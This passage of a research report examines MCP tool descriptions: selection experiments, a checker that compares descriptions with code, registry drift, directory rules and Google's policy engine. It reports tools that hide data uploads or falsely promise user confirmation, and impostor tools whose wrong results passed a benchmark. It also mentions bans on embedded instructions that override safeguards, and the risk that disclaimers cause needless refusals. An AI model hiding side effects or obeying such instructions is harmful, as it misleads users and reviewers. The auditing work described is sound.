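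Clearly stating what the tool does and when to call it (functionality) raised the selection rate from 6.2% to 17.8%. Accuracy raised it from 7.1% to 15.9%, completeness from 8.4% to 14.3%, and conciseness from 9.1% to 10.6%. Completeness added 3.6 points when the request was brief and 8.3 points when it was detailed, perhaps because a detailed request gives the model more to match against the description.

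GPT-4o-mini presumably preferred the accurate descriptions because they were more specific or explained the parameters better, since it could not see the code to check whether they were true. A false description with as much plausible detail might have done equally well. The experiment also recorded only which tool the model chose, not whether the call worked.

In this experiment, cutting clutter increased tool selection by only 1.5 points overall and made no significant difference for brief requests. Authors who want their tool to be selected therefore have little reason to remove facts that an auditor needs, such as the name of the tool's owner, though the extra text still uses tokens.

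Neither rubric measures how well a person understands the text. Wang and colleagues considered readability but left it out of their final list, calling it "a standard for humans more than LLMs", though they also write in the same paper that MCP documentation must be intelligible to human developers as well as precise enough for models. The rubrics also differ on length, since Hasan and colleagues reward a fourth sentence that Wang and colleagues might mark down as irrelevant detail.

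### Fuller descriptions and newer models

Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, tested five newer models in August and September 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They offered each model tools that did the same job and differed in only one respect. To compare descriptions, they gave some tools a brief statement of function and others the same statement plus explanations of parameters or return values.

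To separate the effect of the text from that of the tool's place in the list, Li and colleagues modelled the probability that the model picks tool *i* as

$$\Pr(i) = \frac{\exp(\beta x_i + \gamma_i)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\beta x_j + \gamma_j)}$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the tool has the fuller description and 0 if it has the brief one, *β* is the effect of the fuller description, and *γ<sub>i</sub>* is the effect of the tool's position. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, on requests to open an issue in a code repository, *β* was 1.72. Claude was therefore about 5.6 (*e*<sup>1.72</sup>) times as likely to choose a tool with the fuller description as one with the brief description in the same position.

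With three tools to choose from, the fuller description significantly increased how often models selected the tool in 21 of 30 combinations of model and task, and significantly decreased it in none. A reviewer might ask for explanations like these, so at least this kind of request seems unlikely to make models call a tool less often.

Changes to the input schema had larger effects. When Li and colleagues renamed an email tool's `to` field to `recipient_id`, the models chose that tool over an otherwise identical one in only 1% to 10% of trials. When the field was renamed to `receiver` instead, the share stayed between 35% and 51%. The models may have taken `recipient_id` to mean an internal identifier instead of an email address. A reviewer's request for a more formal field name could therefore affect the agent more than a request for another paragraph of prose.

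### The missing test

None of these studies compared how agents behaved before and after a company changed a description for its lawyers, its compliance staff or a directory's reviewers. A limited search of research preprints found no such test. One may exist elsewhere, particularly inside companies that run directories and see both the rejected and accepted versions.

It is still unclear whether writing tool descriptions for reviewers harms an agent's decisions. The evidence is modestly encouraging, because adding accurate detail mostly helped and the reported harms are too small or too confounded to rely on. But the researchers rewrote descriptions to make them clearer to a model. Legal reviewers may want to reduce liability instead, and the researchers did not test typical legal additions such as hedges, disclaimers and broad warnings.

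Rewriting tool descriptions without evidence of the model's mistakes can lower accuracy, even when the descriptions aren't written for a reviewer. Zhou, Alqudah and colleagues (2026) found in *A Single Rewrite Suffices* that descriptions a model wrote without seeing any routing errors lowered accuracy by 0.8% to 1.4% when the agent chose from a fixed set of tools, but raised it when the agent first had to search for candidates.

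A direct test would compare the author's description with the one that passed review, using the same tools, model and tasks. It would count wrong calls and needless refusals as well as successes, since a disclaimer might make an agent avoid a tool it should use. Human reviewers would answer factual questions about the tool from each version, to show whether the new text informed them better.

Such a test would also have to be larger than the existing ones. A standard design would need about 330 independent tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop like GLM-4.5's in web search, where success fell from 27% to 18%. MCP-Universe has 55 web search tasks. Running both versions on the same tasks and comparing the results task by task could reduce the number needed.

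## Checking descriptions against code on 2,214 servers

Whether a tool's description is true depends on its code. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared descriptions with code for tools from 2,214 MCP servers in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*.

The paper illustrates the problem with a weather tool. The tool's description mentions only a weather query, but its code also saves the city in a local usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. The developer may want this data for harmless recommendations, but neither the model nor a user who reads the description would know that the tool records the query.

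### What counts as an inconsistency

Shi and colleagues represent a tool as a pair *T* = (*D*, *C*), where *D* is the tool definition that the model sees and *C* is the code. A tool has a description-code inconsistency (DCI) under this condition:

$$\mathrm{DCI}(T) := (\Phi_{\text{claim}} \neq \Phi_{\text{act}}) \lor (\Psi_{\text{act}} \nsubseteq \Psi_{\text{claim}})$$

Here Φ is the tool's function, and Ψ is the set of its effects on its surroundings, such as file changes or data transfers. A tool is inconsistent if its claimed function differs from its actual function, or if it has undisclosed effects.

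The condition on effects rules out only omissions. A description that fails to mention that a tool writes to disk is inconsistent, but warning of a write that never happens doesn't violate the condition. A cautious author could therefore meet it by listing every effect the tool might have, although the model and the auditor would learn very little from such a list.

Shi and colleagues divide inconsistencies into seven subtypes, four for function and three for effects, and explain them with variations on a file-search tool:

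| Subtype | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | "Search local files by name." | Searches cloud storage as well |
| Overclaimed functionality | "Search local and cloud files by name." | Searches only local files |
| Misclaimed functionality | "Search local files by name." | Deletes the file |
| Ambiguous functionality | "Process local files." | Searches local files by name |
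| Resource overconsumption | "Search local files by name." | Builds an index of the whole disk first |
| State mutation | "Search local files by name." | Gives every user of the computer full access to the folder, then searches |
| Data leakage | "Search local files by name." | Searches, then uploads the query to a remote server |

The subtypes can overlap. A search of cloud storage has to send the file name to the storage provider, so a tool with an undeclared cloud search arguably leaks data too. Shi and colleagues counted each case under one primary subtype. Ambiguity fits the formal definition least well, because an ambiguous description can still be true. "Process local files" is true of a tool that searches files, but it doesn't help the reader because it is also true of a tool that deletes them.

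The definition doesn't cover usage guidance that makes no claim about the code, or statements such as "actively maintained" that can't be checked against code. A description can therefore pass this check and still contain the kind of wording that led models to call a tool more often in the selection experiments.

### How the checker works

The checker, DCIChecker, never runs a tool. It works from the server's source code in five steps:

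1. It looks for the four usual ways of registering a tool in Python and extracts each tool's name, schema and description.
2. It collects the tool's main function, the project's own helper functions down to a depth of three layers, and any sensitive operations, such as network requests or reads of stored settings that may contain passwords.
3. It gives the description and the code to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, together with the list of subtypes, and asks whether the two agree.
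4. In a separate prompt, it asks the same model to look for disagreement.
5. If both answers give the same label, including the subtype, the checker accepts it. Otherwise a third prompt presents both explanations, and the model decides between them. This prompt tells the model to disregard trivial differences.

The weather tool shows why it helps to ask a model to look for disagreement between the code and the description, as well as whether they agree. The model could reasonably say they agree, because the code does return the weather. Asking it to look for disagreement gives it a reason to mention the analytics service.

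To test the checker, Shi and colleagues drew 200 tools at random from those it had flagged and 200 from those it had passed. Two of the researchers judged each tool independently, and a third settled their disagreements. They found 8 false alarms and 5 missed cases. In the table below, precision is the share of flagged tools that were inconsistent, and recall is the share of inconsistent tools that the checker flagged.

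| Procedure | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only whether text and code agree | 95.88% | 47.21% |
| Ask only whether they disagree | 78.80% | 100.00% |
| Ask both, with a third judgment on conflicts | 96.00% | 97.46% |

The question about agreement missed more than half of the inconsistencies when used alone. The two questions led to different labels for 153 of the 400 tools, so a company that builds an automated reviewer can't assume that "Is this description accurate?" is a neutral question.

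The recall of 97.46% is too high for the whole collection, because half of the sample came from flagged tools, which make up only 11% of the tools the checker compared. Of the 200 sampled tools that the checker passed, 5 (2.5%) were inconsistent. If that rate holds for all 15,123 tools it passed, it missed about 380 inconsistent tools. It correctly flagged about 1,830, so its recall would be about 83%. Because this estimate is based on only five misses, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 68% and 94%.

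Shi and colleagues also tested the checker on 280 artificial cases. For each case, a language model introduced a fault into a matching description and code, and a person picked the best of three versions. The checker detected 263 of the 280 faults. It did worst on ambiguous descriptions, detecting 26 of 40. Agent Scan, a security scanner from the company Snyk, flagged only 69 of the 280 cases, so a clean result from a general scanner is weak evidence that a description is true.

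The checker's prompts are also narrower than the definition. Under them, a permanent change counts only when the description implies that the tool just reads data, so the checker might miss an undisclosed write by any other tool.

### How common the mismatches are

Shi and colleagues extracted 19,200 tools, of which 17,030 had a description that the checker could compare with the code. The checker flagged 1,907 as inconsistent, which is 9.93% of all the tools and 11.20% of those it compared. Correcting for the error rates in the 400-tool sample would raise the share of inconsistent tools among those with a description to about 13%.

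The problem looks larger when counted by server, as 775 of the 2,214 (35.00%) had at least one inconsistent tool. An agent connected to five servers picked at random from this collection would have an 88% chance of being offered such a tool. Only 183 servers had three or more inconsistent tools, but they accounted for 60.30% of all cases. Inconsistencies on the same server were often of the same subtype, perhaps because the developers had used the same template or habits throughout. A reviewer who finds one mismatch therefore has good reason to check the server's other tools for the same fault.

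Overclaiming was the most common subtype, with 35.40% of cases, partly because the taxonomy splits omissions into several subtypes. Shi and colleagues suggest that many developers describe capabilities they hope to add. Mismatches of function made up 75.2% of cases in total, and undeclared side effects the remaining 24.8%. When Wang and colleagues had a smaller model look for defects, it found undeclared behaviour more often than described behaviour that didn't exist.

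Another 2,170 tools had no description. The standard Python software for building MCP servers can take the description from the comment at the top of a function, and Shi and colleagues think some developers don't realise this. If they leave the comment out, the model gets only a name and a schema. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, found descriptions for 2,759 of 2,766 tools. But Afsar tested JavaScript packages and could count tools only on the 195 of 400 servers that started. Missing descriptions may be mainly confined to Python servers or unfinished projects.

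Shi and colleagues studied only Python servers whose source code is public. Across the wider field, *Ads for Agents* (2026) reports 332,130 servers that exist only as remote services, 151,497 that exist only as packages to install, and 21,129 that exist as both. Outsiders usually can't read the code of a remote service, so for the remote-only servers, about two thirds of the total, only the provider or a directory that obtains the code from the provider could run a check like this one.

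### What a false description does to an agent

Shi and colleagues inspected real tools and inferred the likely consequence of each mismatch between description and code, without running any agents. One tool is described as providing local weather forecasts, but its code looks up exchange rates, so an agent that picks it for a weather question will fail. A tool that supposedly runs database queries "safely" executes any command it receives and makes the changes permanent. A tool that should only repeat a message also returns a secret key from the server's settings.

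The description of one trading tool includes the sentence "A confirmation prompt requires explicit user approval before execution", but the code submits the order at once. A model that relies on this sentence may place an order without first asking the user, and a reviewer who relies on it may approve the tool. The author may have been thinking of the client, which should ask for consent before a sensitive call under the MCP specification, but the server cannot guarantee that it will.

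Another description reads "Convert local PDF file to Markdown using OCR" (text recognition), while the code uploads the file to an outside service. Shi and colleagues take this as a false claim that the conversion happens locally. But "local" could mean just that the file is on the user's computer, in which case the description is true. On either reading, the author left out the upload, which anyone converting a confidential contract would want to know about.

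These cases show that harm is possible, but not how often it occurs. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did run an agent with mismatched tools. On four servers, they replaced tools with impostors that kept the original descriptions but returned altered results. The agent received wrong values in 15 of 16 tasks, but the benchmark counted every task as a success, so a developer monitoring only task completion would have missed the errors. Because the researchers built the impostors to return wrong values, the experiment doesn't measure how much harm ordinary mismatches do.

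### Two texts by the same author

A false claim in a tool's description misleads both the model that chooses the tool and the reviewer who approves it. Separate texts for the two readers would not fix this, because the tool's author would presumably write both, and MCP has no built-in way to check either against the code. The reviewer would also have two sets of claims to check.

A study of text written mainly for people supports this. In *Don’t believe everything you read*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared the code of 10,240 servers with their manifests and README files (the introductions that accompany published code). On about 13% of the servers, the documentation covered less than 80% of what the code could do. The 13% figure is not comparable with the 35.00% above, because Shi and colleagues counted any server with at least one tool whose description did not match its code, while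 Li, Ma and colleagues did not count documentation that claimed more than the code could do.

One server in the study, for a brokerage's trading interface, has functions for submitting and cancelling orders that its documentation doesn't mention. A person who relied on the README would not learn that the server can trade. The model might learn this from the functions' names if the server offers them as tools. Popularity doesn't guarantee that the documentation matches the code. The two fully matched on 53.5% of servers with fewer than ten stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users mark projects they like, but on only 29.1% of those with 1,000 to 9,999.

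A separate text for human reviewers could still reduce omissions, because an author who leaves out a side effect to keep the model's text short could disclose it there. But this longer text may be just as false, and reviewers could detect that only by comparing it with the code or the tool's behaviour.

Shi and colleagues therefore recommend more checking. They ask developers to update descriptions whenever the code changes, to claim only what the code does, and to disclose side effects, data transfers and unusual costs. They suggest that registries could require evidence that a tool's description matches its code before publishing it, show users whether the tool has passed a check, and reject clear mismatches. Some directories already require descriptions to match behaviour. Shi and colleagues did not test any of these measures. If a registry rejected tools on the checker's verdict alone,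 about one in 25 rejections would be wrong, so it would need an appeals process.

### Descriptions that change after review

A check before publication covers only the text and code as they are on that day. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) measured how soon the text changes by comparing 120 copies of the official MCP registry from 30 April to 28 July 2026. The registry grew from 3,510 to 18,966 servers in that time. Its descriptions summarize whole servers in at most 100 characters, and are not the descriptions of individual tools that the model receives.

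| Time since the first look | Servers with a changed description | Servers with any change to their entry |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3.32% | 11.87% |
| 60 days | 5.52% | 16.30% |
| 89 days | 6.85% | 19.11% |

The 30-day figures are the most reliable. The 89-day figures come from overlapping groups of servers in the small early registry, and Bharti treats the 19.11% as a weak trend.

A reviewer who worked from the daily rate of change would greatly overestimate these shares. On a typical day, 1.47% of entries changed. If each change struck a server at random, the share of entries changed after 30 days would be

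$$1 - (1 - 0.0147)^{30} \approx 36\%$$

This is three times the measured share. The formula fails because some servers change repeatedly. The 5% of servers that changed most often produced 61% of all changes, while three quarters of servers never changed during the study.

Bharti ranked servers by their earlier changes to test whether, given this concentration, a directory could recheck only the servers that change most. Rechecking the top 5% caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed later, because few servers had earlier changes to rank them by. The ranking also missed all the newly arrived servers, which made up about half of the servers with changed descriptions.

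Bharti instead recommends storing a hash of the text with each verdict, repeating the review as soon as the hash changes, and regularly sweeping the whole registry. The workload seems manageable for an automated reviewer, since about 39 descriptions a day changed in the last month of the study. A weekly sweep would add about 2,700 checks a day.

Bharti also runs a commercial scanner that had checked each description only once. By 28 July, 747 of its 18,543 verdicts (4.03%) applied to text that the registry no longer published. For 379 of these, the publisher had replaced the text before the scanner checked it, because the scanner used an outdated copy. An auditor who finds an approval on file therefore needs to know both the review date and which version of the text the reviewer saw.

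Publishers did not seem to revise their tool descriptions in response to public warnings. Descriptions on servers with a scanner warning changed about as often as those on other servers (0.93 times the usual rate). However, the sample was small, and the publishers may never have seen the warnings.

Nobody can repeat Bharti's measurement for tool descriptions from the registry alone. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined all 72,606 version records in the registry and found no tool definitions, because the registry's format has no place for them. But tool descriptions do change. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) lists rewording them, sometimes while adding new parameters, among the ways servers evolve. Bharti's rates may not apply to these texts, which can be much longer and may change whenever the code does.

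Kraishan also found that 370 of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version had moved their remote service to a different host while keeping the same name in the registry. This matters more than rewording because a user who had approved the server by name would now be sending data to another machine, and MCP does not alert clients to such a move.

A tool's behaviour can change even when its description and the server's version number stay the same. Chen and colleagues repeatedly sent the same requests to 59 tools on 16 servers over eleven weeks, keeping each server's version fixed. Seven tools began to give different responses. Three were weather tools with updated content, and three returned differently worded error messages after a reinstallation installed a newer version of another program. The seventh recommended pages of Amazon's cloud documentation, and within 55 days its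 answers no longer resembled the originals. Chen and colleagues saw no sign of malice in any of these changes.

A matching hash therefore shows that a description hasn't changed since the reviewer approved it, but not that it is still true.

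## What OpenAI and Anthropic require of descriptions in their directories

Shi and colleagues suggested that registries could reject tools whose descriptions clearly contradict their code. OpenAI and Anthropic already require a tool's description to match its behaviour, and also limit what an author may tell the model. OpenAI's directory offers plugins for ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. A plugin may contain an MCP server, written instructions for the model, or both. Anthropic's directory is for Claude, and Anthropic calls the MCP servers listed there connectors.

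### The rules for the text

As of October 2026, OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require every tool to have a description that explains its purpose and behaviour, when to use it, and any relevant limitations or side effects. In April 2026, OpenAI asked only for a clear and accurate description of the tool's purpose and what it does.

Anthropic's Software Directory Policy requires "narrow, unambiguous natural language" on what a tool does and when Claude should invoke it. The two sets of rules overlap heavily:

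| Matter | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, and when to use the tool | Required | Required |
| Limits and side effects | Required where relevant | No separate duty, but the text must precisely match what the tool does |
| Other providers' tools | No favouring or disparaging them, no attempt to win the model's choice from them | No interference with Claude's calls to them, no confusion or conflict with them |
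| Breadth | No triggering beyond the user's explicit intent and the plugin's purpose | Narrow wording, so that Claude calls the tool at appropriate times |
| Instructions to the model | No overriding of platform instructions or safeguards | No behaviour unrelated to the tool's function, no instructions fetched from elsewhere |
| Encoded instructions | The same rules apply to them | Banned |

Anthropic's checklist for developers includes the advice "Describe what the tool does, and don't tell Claude how to behave." Taken literally, this contradicts the requirement to state when to invoke the tool, because that is itself an instruction about behaviour. But Anthropic's listed grounds for rejection are narrower, and the policy requires behavioural guidance to be human-readable, which implies that some is acceptable. An instruction such as "Ask for the travel date before calling" would probably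 pass. Anthropic's previous policy had no clause on hidden or encoded instructions.

Both companies have some rules that refer to the author's intent, which a reviewer can't see. OpenAI forbids any "attempt to influence" the model's choice between plugins, yet every clear description influences that choice. OpenAI also bars unverifiable claims from a plugin's public listing but doesn't repeat that ban in its rules for tool descriptions, so a phrase such as "actively maintained" might be acceptable in a tool description.

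### OpenAI's advice on getting the right calls

OpenAI's *Optimize Metadata* advises developers to begin a description with "Use this when…" and to name cases where the tool should not be used, such as "Do not use for reminders". Both fit the directory's rules because they supply the required usage guidance and narrow the tool's scope. OpenAI also tells developers to treat metadata "like product copy", which it explains as a need for "iteration, testing, and analytics". The directory would still refuse a description written as advertising.

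To test the metadata, a developer collects three kinds of prompts and writes down the expected behaviour for each. In a direct prompt, the user names the product. In an indirect prompt, the user describes the desired outcome without naming the tool. A negative prompt is a request that a built-in tool or another tool should handle. The developer runs the set, records which tool the model called and with what arguments, then changes one metadata field and runs the set again.

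OpenAI glosses precision as "did the right tool run?" and recall as "did the tool run when it should?" The standard definitions are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

Here *TP* is the number of prompts on which the tool ran and should have, *FP* the number on which it ran but shouldn't have, and *FN* the number on which it should have run but didn't. With invented figures, a test of two descriptions might come out like this:

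| Description | Calls on 30 suitable prompts | Calls on 20 negative prompts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 18 | 1 | 95% | 60% |
| Broad | 27 | 9 | 75% | 90% |

A provider who charges per call would prefer the broad description, but OpenAI asks for "high precision on negative prompts" before small gains in recall. It presumably means few wrong calls, because every call on a negative prompt is an error, so precision on those prompts alone can never be above zero.

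This priority agrees with the ban on overly broad triggering and suits real use, where most messages have nothing to do with any one tool. If only 1 message in 100 called for the tool and the error rates above held, the narrow text would cause about 8 wrong calls for every right one, and the broad text about 50. Error rates in real use should be much lower, because good negative prompts are near misses and most real messages are not, but the broad text would probably still do worse.

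The method's weakness is that the developer decides which prompts are negative. A travel company could label "I want a weekend away" as an indirect prompt for its train tool, and a broad description would then score well on both measures. A reviewer would learn more about the tool's intended scope by seeing the labelled prompts than by reading the description alone.

OpenAI recommends keeping a log of revisions with timestamps and test results, and having reviewers check the changes for ambiguous wording before deployment. It doesn't say whether these reviewers are the developer's colleagues or OpenAI's staff. The log would be good audit evidence, because it would record each change to the text and how the model's calls changed with it. But OpenAI doesn't list the log among the materials for a submission.

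OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* requires five positive test cases and three negative ones for each submission. With only three negative cases, a tool that wrongly ran on half of all negative prompts would still pass all three one time in eight. OpenAI's sample negative cases for a note-taking plugin are requests to transfer $100, to delete all notes and to show notes from a workspace that the user can't access. Cases like these test whether the plugin stays within its capabilities and permissions, but they show little about whether its description leads the model to call it for requests that a competitor should handle.

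### Three sentences for one tool

The tool and the sentences in this example are invented. `find_trains` looks up departure times between French stations. (The invented `refund_order` wouldn't do here, because both companies exclude tools that transfer money, so they would probably refuse it whatever its description.)

| Invented sentence | Likely result |
|---|---|
| "Use this when the user wants train times between two French stations, not to buy tickets." | Clearly allowed |
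| "Use this when the user is planning a trip within France." | Borderline |
| "Always call this before any other travel tool, because their timetables are out of date." | Clearly refused |

The sentence about train times follows OpenAI's template and states a limit that a reviewer can check. The sentence about outdated timetables disparages rivals and tells the model to prefer this tool, which breaks both companies' rules even if the rivals' timetables are out of date.

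The sentence about planning a trip is harder to judge. Someone who asks how to get from Lyon to Marseille on Friday hasn't mentioned trains, but would want the tool to run. OpenAI tells developers to test indirect prompts like this one. Someone who asks for a hotel in Nice is also planning a trip within France, but a call to `find_trains` would go beyond that user's explicit intent. A reviewer could reject the sentence because of the hotel request or accept it because of the Lyon request. The author could avoid the problem by writing "Use this when the user asks how to get from one French town to another", which covers the Lyon request but not the hotel request.

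OpenAI's *Define tools* asks authors to distinguish a tool from similar ones. Within one plugin this is simple, since the description of `find_trains` can refer the model to another tool for buses. If the better tool belongs to another company, the author can write "not for buses" but can't recommend the other plugin by name. OpenAI forbids favouring other plugins as well as disparaging them, which prevents honest referrals along with paid ones.

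The same page advises authors to describe "the user intent, not the implementation". That helps the model match a request to a tool, but it could lead an author to leave out something an auditor needs to know, such as the undisclosed upload in Shi and colleagues' PDF converter. OpenAI's directory now requires authors to disclose side effects, and an upload like that should count as one. The sample description for a tool that lists projects in OpenAI's *Build an MCP server* is a single sentence that begins "Use this when the user wants to find or review projects". It tells the model when to call the tool, but an auditor has to infer the rest from the schema and annotations.

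OpenAI also lets a server supply instructions that apply across its tools, for example to call `get_project` before updating a project. ChatGPT and Codex use these instructions alongside the tool definitions, so a reviewer has to read them too.

### Separate tools for separate operations

Some rules govern how a developer divides a server into tools. Anthropic rejects any single tool that both reads and writes, even if its description explains which operations are safe. An example is an `api_request` tool whose `method` argument can be GET, which fetches data, or DELETE. The developer must split such a tool into a read-only one and at least one that writes, ideally with separate tools for creating, updating and deleting.

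The likely reason is that Claude handles permission tool by tool. A tool marked as read-only can run without asking the user each time, while one marked as destructive always needs approval. A catch-all tool that both searches and deletes fits neither label. If it were marked read-only, deletions would run without approval, and if it were marked destructive, the user would have to approve every search. A careful description can't fix this, because it only guides the model, while the label determines whether the user is asked.

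OpenAI requires a separate tool for each operation that the model can call. It bars designs that let the model search for an operation, fetch its schema and run it through a generic executor, unless the developer has individually exposed every available operation for review. Under such a design, a server with 500 operations could offer only `search_operations`, `get_schema` and `run_operation`, and a reviewer would see just those three definitions. The developer could also add more operations after approval without changing the text the reviewer had read.

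Anthropic accepts tools for which the caller writes the query or the endpoint path, provided that the description includes the API's name or a link to its documentation, so the reviewer can look up what the tool can do. OpenAI's rule would probably exclude many of these tools.

Anthropic gives the opposite general advice to developers who use Claude through its API, where no directory reviewer is involved. It recommends grouping `create_pr`, `review_pr` and `merge_pr`, three steps in handling a proposed code change, into one tool with an `action` argument, on the grounds that having fewer tools makes it clearer to Claude which one to select. The grouped tool might comply with the directory's ban on mixing reads and writes, since all three actions arguably write something, but Anthropic prefers separate tools in the directory.

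### What splitting does to the agent

If each operation is a separate tool, five connected servers with eight operations each would offer the model 40 tools, twice the 20 that OpenAI suggests staying under at the start of a turn. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites two studies in which models called functions less accurately as the number of tools grew or as similar tools were added. Splitting one tool into several may well create similar ones.

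*Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) reports the most direct measurement, a test of nine models on 32 variants of the same tools, with between 0.07 and 10.6 times the original number of functions (about 2 to 318 for an original set of 30). Splitting the tools largely preserved performance, while merging them fully cut the success rate by a median of 19 percentage points. When the number of tools stayed the same, merging related operations consistently worked better than merging random or mismatched ones.

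*MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (2026) found that moderate consolidation worked best for nearly all the models tested, while heavy consolidation led to more failures, especially with weaker models such as FunctionGemma and xLAM-2. Having only two broad tools may have made it easier for the models to pick the right one, but they still had to fill in its arguments correctly, which was the main bottleneck. With a catch-all tool, the model must also choose the operation in the arguments.

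Neither benchmark tested the directories' own rules. Anthropic's minimum of one read tool and one write tool allows moderate consolidation, so it should do little harm to an agent's performance and may prevent the failures of fully merged tools. OpenAI's rule of one tool per operation could do more harm if the *MCP-GRANITE* result holds for stronger models, but the *Action-Space Shaping* results for splitting tools suggest that the loss would be small.

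Tool search can reduce how much of the model's context a long tool list uses. In OpenAI's version, the model may at first see only a server's name and description. OpenAI advises keeping each group to fewer than ten functions. Tool search resembles the search-and-execute design that the directory bars, except that the model searches definitions the developer has individually exposed for review.

*Action-Space Shaping* also reports that removing descriptions left every model close to its original score. Descriptions had much more influence in the selection experiments, where rival tools did the same job, so a tool's name and schema may be good substitutes only when the tools clearly differ. If so, the rules on wording matter most where plugins compete.

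### Who reviews the text, and when

Software checks the descriptions before people do. When a developer submits a connector, Anthropic scans it automatically and by default lists it with the label "Community". Anthropic may then use an automated assessment to pick out listings that look highly useful and move them to "Verified" review, in which reviewers run a functional test of each tool. Anthropic tells users that a Verified label isn't a security audit and that the developer can change the tools after review.

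OpenAI also starts with automated checks. A developer must fix certain errors before submitting but can leave other findings for the review team, which tests the plugin using the developer's own test cases. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* is less definite about human review, stating only that OpenAI "may perform automated scans or manual reviews".

The companies differ more in what happens after publication. OpenAI used to require a new reviewed version for any change to an approved description, as a member of its staff explained in *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*. Now it scans each published server daily. If a developer rewords a description, the model keeps getting the old text until the new text passes automated checks. A person gets involved if the developer appeals.

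While OpenAI reviews an update, it holds back only the tool's definition, and the server's new code takes effect immediately. In OpenAI's example, a developer adds a `folder` argument to a search tool. During the review, users keep the old definition without that argument, but their calls go to the changed server. OpenAI therefore tells developers to keep the server compatible with the approved text. If a developer doesn't, the review prolongs the inconsistency between the description and the code, because the corrected description has to wait.

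Anthropic has no comparable hold for connectors. According to Anthropic, developers can add, change or remove tools by deploying the change to their server, without resubmitting the connector. Anthropic's policy provides for ongoing reviews, but Claude can receive new wording before any reviewer has seen it. For plugins, whose files the directory tracks, Anthropic scans each new version and keeps serving the last published one if the new version fails. An auditor can therefore assume that the model received the definition approved at the time of a call if the tool belongs to an OpenAI plugin, but not if it belongs to an Anthropic connector.

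### Developers' accounts

The accounts that follow are anecdotes. People are more likely to post about a failed submission than a smooth one, so these accounts can't show how common the problems are.

In the OpenAI forum thread *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup*, one developer reported that the same app had been rejected four times, each time after a wait of one to two weeks. The rejection email objected to an annotation but didn't name the tool. Another developer was repeatedly told that test cases had failed, but found no sign in the server's logs that anyone had run them. OpenAI staff replied that they were working on more informative emails. In *MCP connector rejected with {“detail”:”Connector is not safe”}*, OpenAI staff acknowledged that their safety scanner had wrongly flagged some connectors, including ones that only read internal directory data.

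*How to Submit Your MCP Server to Anthropic's Connector Directory* (QRflows, 2026) describes a form on which developers are asked to confirm that read and write tools are separate. QRflows had received no reply after about a month. AiDD's *Response to Anthropic MCP Review Team Feedback* (2025) quotes four demands from the reviewers: access for testing, annotations, a reference to the privacy policy, and an icon.

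None of these developers quotes a rejection over the wording of a tool description. Alpic, which sells a tool for checking apps before submission, comes closest in *Why your ChatGPT App is getting rejected*. Drawing on dozens of submissions, it suggests that when test cases pass for the developer but fail in review, the description may not be detailed enough. Without published decisions, an author can't know how reviewers would treat a borderline sentence like the one about planning a trip.

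Some developers had the opposite problem: the model didn't call their approved or finished tools. One of them, in *Golden prompt set for ChatGPT Apps*, had followed OpenAI's metadata guide. The tool ran when the user named it but rarely in response to "I want to book a trip", although its description explicitly covered booking trips. It did run in another company's testing software. In *When Do Our Apps Surface To Users?*, a developer estimated that 5 million people a week typed requests closely matching the app's description, yet the app had about 50 users a day and later only one or two. ChatGPT may not have been offering unconnected apps to its model, in which case better wording couldn't have helped.

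In *MCP tool calls only fire when the app is explicitly selected*, someone complained that ChatGPT recognised an app by name but didn't call its tools. A developer tried to reproduce the problem on 30 August with GPT-5.6 Sol and a notes app. The model called the tool in all 12 trials with the original description and all 12 with a rewritten one. The person who had complained then confirmed that newer versions of ChatGPT no longer had the problem. Every prompt named the app and no other app was installed, so the test could not show whether a better description helps.

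## Google's policy engine and the record of a call

Directories mostly check a tool's description before users come to rely on the tool. Google Cloud offers businesses a feature called semantic governance policies, which runs a check every time an agent tries to use a tool and also depends on the description. A company writes its rules in plain English, for instance that agents must not process refunds above $75 automatically, and a policy engine compares each proposed call with them. The engine uses its own language model to apply the rules as written. Google released the feature as a public preview on 29 June 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). Since 26 October it has also covered agents that run on models from other companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

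### How the engine blocks a call

Google Cloud uses the example of a marketing agent to explain the sequence. The agent's company has the rule "Disallow creating or initiating any marketing campaigns without explicit manager approval."

1. A user asks the agent to help design a campaign for a product launch. They discuss strategy and draft emails over several turns. The policy engine does nothing, because the calling model hasn't proposed a tool call.
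2. The user tells the agent to start the campaign. The model proposes a call to `initiate_marketing_campaign` with the name "Fall Launch" and a budget of 50,000.
3. The Agent Gateway, which sits between the agent and its model, intercepts this response. It sends the proposed call, the rules and the chat history to the policy engine.
4. The engine finds no manager's approval in the history and returns the verdict `DENY`. The agent never receives the proposed call, only a reason for the refusal, which it can pass on to the user.

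In a second version, the user adds that a named vice president has reviewed the brief and approved the budget. The engine finds this approval in the conversation and returns `ALLOW`, so the call goes ahead.

The only evidence of approval in this example is the user's own statement. An `ALLOW` verdict therefore shows only that the user claimed to have the manager's permission. A company that needs the manager's actual consent would have to get it outside the chat.

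By default, the engine also checks whether the call fits what the user asked for. If a user asks for a calendar summary and the model proposes `send_email`, the engine should reject the call even if no rule mentions email. Both checks depend on what the tool does, which the engine infers largely from the tool's name, parameters and description.

### Rules that depend on another author's words

According to Google Cloud, agents and governance layers "require more detail than a human would" to understand when a tool applies. Its example of an insufficient description is "Search for items." The improved version specifies a content catalogue, lists what the user can search by, and states when to use the tool and that it returns the top ten results.

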